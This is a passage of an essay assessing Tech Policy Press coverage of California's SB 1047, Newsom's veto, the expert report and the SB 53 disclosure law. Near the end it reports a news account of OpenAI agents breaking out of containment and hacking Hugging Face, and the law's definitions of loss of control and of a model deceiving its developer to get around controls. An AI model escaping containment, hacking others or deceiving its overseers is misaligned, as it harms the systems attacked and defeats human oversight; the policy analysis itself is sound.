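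The evidence is best for Anthropic. It had offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it, and had asked for the limit on penalties and the removal of the Frontier Model Division. Wiener proposed the August amendments in response to several stakeholders, including Anthropic, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #40* from the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization co-sponsored the bill. Lau and colleagues didn't explain what Amazon or Alphabet had asked for.

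They also made the same mistake as Eleveld and Jaisimha about when the attorney general could sue. The roundup quoted Anthropic's August 21 letter to Newsom on another point, but in the same letter Anthropic (2024) complained that the attorney general could still seek injunctions to enforce the entire bill "before any harm has occurred".

The roundup named Anthropic, Musk, Bengio and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as supporters. Its list of opponents included Lofgren, the eight House members, Nancy Pelosi, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several "technology advocacy organizations". One of these organizations was NetChoice, which the roundup's item on Google's antitrust case described more informatively as a tech trade association.

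Lau and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "endorsed" the amended bill because its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but "leaned in favor" would have been more accurate. Anthropic did write the words about benefits and costs, but its next sentence began, "However, we are not certain of this". It presented its letter as a list of pros and cons to help Newsom decide, and never asked him to sign. Anthropic liked the requirement that companies adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, and expected compliance costs to be manageable. It still disliked the checks on computing customers, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the whistleblower protections, which it called "overly expansive" and open to abuse.

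Anthropic said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. According to CalMatters, the company did not report any spending on lobbying the state until 2025, after the bill was amended.

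## How did it cover the veto and the successor law, SB 53?

Tech Policy Press barely covered the veto when it happened. Newsom rejected SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and two days later Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2024) published the site's *September 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* without mentioning the bill, which the August roundup had covered. The September roundup dealt mostly with federal policy, though it also covered a lawsuit against two California laws on election deepfakes. The veto may have come too late in the month to be included. Tech Policy Press does not appear to have run a separate article on the veto that week, and its fuller accounts date from 2025.

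### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) to the state Senate, Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also disagreed with opponents who wanted to leave the matter to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

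Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about what AI systems can do and where their abilities are heading.

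The complaint about settings fits a hiring tool better than it fits the harms in SB 1047. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework helper. The point about small models is stronger, but it is a reason to regulate more models, which the bill's industry opponents weren't asking for. Newsom didn't suggest another threshold or mention open models, which had been central to Brooks's essay and Meta's objections.

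According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Wiener said the veto left everyone less safe and called it a "missed opportunity" for California to lead on technology as it had on data privacy and net neutrality. Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", to dominate. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had also wanted the bill vetoed.

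Newsom did sign narrower AI bills that fall. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation SB 1047*, Friedland (2024) listed among them AB 2013, a bill on disclosing training data.

### Did the governor's expert report delay action?

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of researchers, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to recommend how the state should regulate AI. The group published its final report in June 2025. On June 23, Tech Policy Press ran a critical response by two outside contributors, *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025). Jonathan Mehta Stein is a civil rights attorney who founded the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, and David Evan Harris advises the organization.

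They argued that the report did not substantively discuss liability, which they considered critical to balanced regulation. In their view, people injured by a company's product should be able to hold the company to account. They also thought that commissioning the report had used up time. Because the report appeared more than halfway through the legislative year, they expected serious work on AI liability to stall until at least 2026. They compared the tactic to the "deny and delay playbook" of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and wrote that Newsom had, "intentionally or not", stifled the most meaningful liability legislation for at least two years. Worse, in their view, legislators might now assume that he would veto any future liability bill.

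The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. Commissioning a study can postpone a decision, but Newsom's experts didn't deny the danger. By Stein and Harris's own account, the report described some possible harms from AI as severe and potentially irreversible.

Newsom's stated purpose for the report, which Stein and Harris quoted, was to help California develop "workable guardrails" through a scientific analysis of frontier models and their capabilities and risks. A group with that assignment could reasonably spend most of its effort on evidence. But leaving out liability is harder to defend, because liability is an obvious candidate for a guardrail and Newsom had written in the veto message that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable".

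Stein and Harris overstated what California had lost, though. They wrote that SB 1047 would have let "harmed parties" seek accountability, but the bill left enforcement mainly to the attorney general. They also wrote that it held companies liable only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million, which omits the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred. They said Californians now lacked protection from scams, deepfakes and discrimination, but SB 1047 would have done little about any of these. Even without the bill, AI companies could be held liable under California's general negligence law. Stein and Harris acknowledged that courts might settle such cases, but thought it could take a decade or more.

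One liability bill did become law in 2025. AB 316, which Newsom signed that October, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The change is modest, since it creates no new duty of care and a defendant can still dispute what caused the harm or whether it was foreseeable. But the law applies to AI systems of any size and to far smaller harms than SB 1047 covered, so it may be more useful to an ordinary injured person than that bill would have been.

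The prediction of a complete stall was too gloomy. Newsom signed SB 53, which requires disclosure, exactly a year after the veto, although California still has no law that makes frontier developers take reasonable care against catastrophe. Stein and Harris themselves noticed that the report favored "evidence-generating policy" and could help several bills, including SB 53.

### How SB 53 became a disclosure law

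When Stein and Harris wrote, SB 53 was a small bill. They described it as reviving two parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Wiener introduced the bill on January 7, 2025, and the Senate passed it on May 28, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The vote was 37–0, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

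The bill grew after that vote. On July 9, Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that amendments would require the largest AI companies to make public disclosures, following the working group's principle of "trust, but verify". Under that principle, companies choose their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, while the government gets some means of checking.

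An Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis from that summer described amendments to SB 53 that would have required outside auditors to check every year, from 2030, whether developers were following their own safety protocols, but the final law has no such requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a report for the San Francisco Public Press, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the tech industry.

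On September 30, the day after Newsom signed SB 53, Tech Policy Press published *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025), which traced the law from SB 1047 through the veto and the working group. Cristiano Lima-Strong is a senior editor at the publication, so this was staff reporting, and it is much more careful than the 2024 explainer. But he explained little about how the bill changed. He wrote that Wiener's office had made changes to "more closely align" with the experts' report, but didn't mention that the requirement to publish safety frameworks was new that summer, or that an audit requirement had been added and later removed. He also dated the bill's introduction to both January and February.

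His description of SB 1047 is a bigger problem. He wrote that the bill "as initially written" would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. Even the first version let developers train a model without that determination, and the final bill no longer included it. Readers who relied on this article to compare the two bills would be comparing SB 53 with a stricter version of SB 1047 than the one Newsom vetoed.

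### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, more than 10^26 operations, but without the $100 million test. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the important duties apply to this group.

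| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Level of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident |
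| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computing, 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Lima-Strong got the revenue threshold right and mentioned a computing threshold without giving the number. He wrote that developers must "disclose" a safety framework. They must also comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. The framework has to explain how the company decides when a model poses a catastrophic risk, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. Because the law lets each company write its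 own rules, a company could comply by following lenient ones, and setting more ambitious rules increases its risk of a penalty.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report contains little more than a contact method, a release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Lima-Strong wrote that the reports would detail how companies "plan to uphold" their frameworks, which makes the reports sound more like statements of intent than they are.

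He also left out that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, mentioning only that members of the public can. He wrote that companies must regularly send that office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk, but the requirement covers only risks from a large developer's internal use of its models. This is one of the law's more unusual provisions because it applies to models the public has never seen, though the summaries are confidential.

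He overstated the whistleblower protections, writing that companies could not retaliate against "staff" who disclosed serious dangers. The new protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 1047 would also have protected some contractors and unpaid advisers. Three months later, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

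Lima-Strong did not mention SB 53's penalties, which are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the $1 million maximum is 0.2 percent of that revenue, and it would be negligible for the largest AI companies. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skipped its transparency report would break the law but not face a fine under it.

SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one respect, though. The attorney general can seek the $1 million penalty as soon as a large developer fails to publish a required document, whereas SB 1047's far larger penalties required harm or an imminent threat.

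SB 53 also avoids most of the argument about open models. A developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model with little compute isn't covered. The law doesn't require the original developer to put safeguards on versions modified by others, and it doesn't prohibit the developer from releasing a model.

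It is harder to see how SB 53 met Newsom's objection to size thresholds. He had vetoed a bill that covered only large, expensive models, then signed one that used the same computing threshold and put most of its duties on companies with high revenue. The legislature did acknowledge that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. But SB 53's threshold is harder to update than SB 1047's, although Newsom had asked for adaptability. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the threshold every year, while under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The better explanation for his change of mind is that SB 53 required much less of the companies it covered, and that his own experts had recommended the approach.

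### Who supported it

Lima-Strong thought SB 53 had support from a broader range of groups than SB 1047. Anthropic supported it before Newsom signed it, a clearer position than it took in its cautious 2024 letter. Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the law's passage a win for California and the industry, and Tech Oversight California called it a victory for the movement to hold Big Tech's chief executives accountable.

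Meta and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, were polite about SB 53. Meta called it "a positive step", and OpenAI was pleased that it created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". Lima-Strong noted, citing Politico, that neither had openly championed it. OpenAI was probably referring to a provision that lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services decides the federal rule is at least as strict.

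Two trade groups that count some of the same companies as members, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Lima-Strong did well to report this alongside the companies' own responses, since a company can welcome a law in its own name while its trade association fights it.

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said that SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for startups but risked squeezing them out by regulating how companies develop the technology. Little in the law seems to support that concern. A startup would have no duties until it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and even then it would be exempt from the safety framework and the fines until its revenue passed $500 million. McCune also wanted the federal government to lead on regulation and said that talks with the House and Senate about a national standard were encouraging.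 Lima-Strong read this as a hint that Congress might override California's rules.

Nobody in the article called the law too weak, though Stein and Harris had said on the same site in June that they wished the year's AI bills went further.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Since then, Tech Policy Press articles and episodes of Hendrix's podcast about the law are hard to find. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, an analysis by three DLA Piper lawyers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), ran on the site in September, but it was about the new session's bills, on matters such as automated firing, AI in health care and chatbots for children.

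The local news site Mission Local reported on an early test of SB 53 in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). According to the article, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. Under the law's definition, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts without injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

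Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. SB 1047 might well have covered the hack, because an incident only had to raise the risk of critical harm, though lawyers could have disputed whether this one did. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, also concluded that California would need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

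Outsiders can't yet judge enforcement well. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymized summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports aren't due until January 1, 2027.

Newsom has since reopened some of the questions he closed in 2024. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described two new laws on AI auditing. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the other a registry for people who conduct audits. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. But on September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by November 16, policies on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting.

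Lima-Strong wrote that SB 53 could become a template for other states if the federal government didn't preempt it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but in mid-November Moses still listed it among California's current laws. The more immediate federal pressure came from the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, which was targeting California's AI laws, among others.
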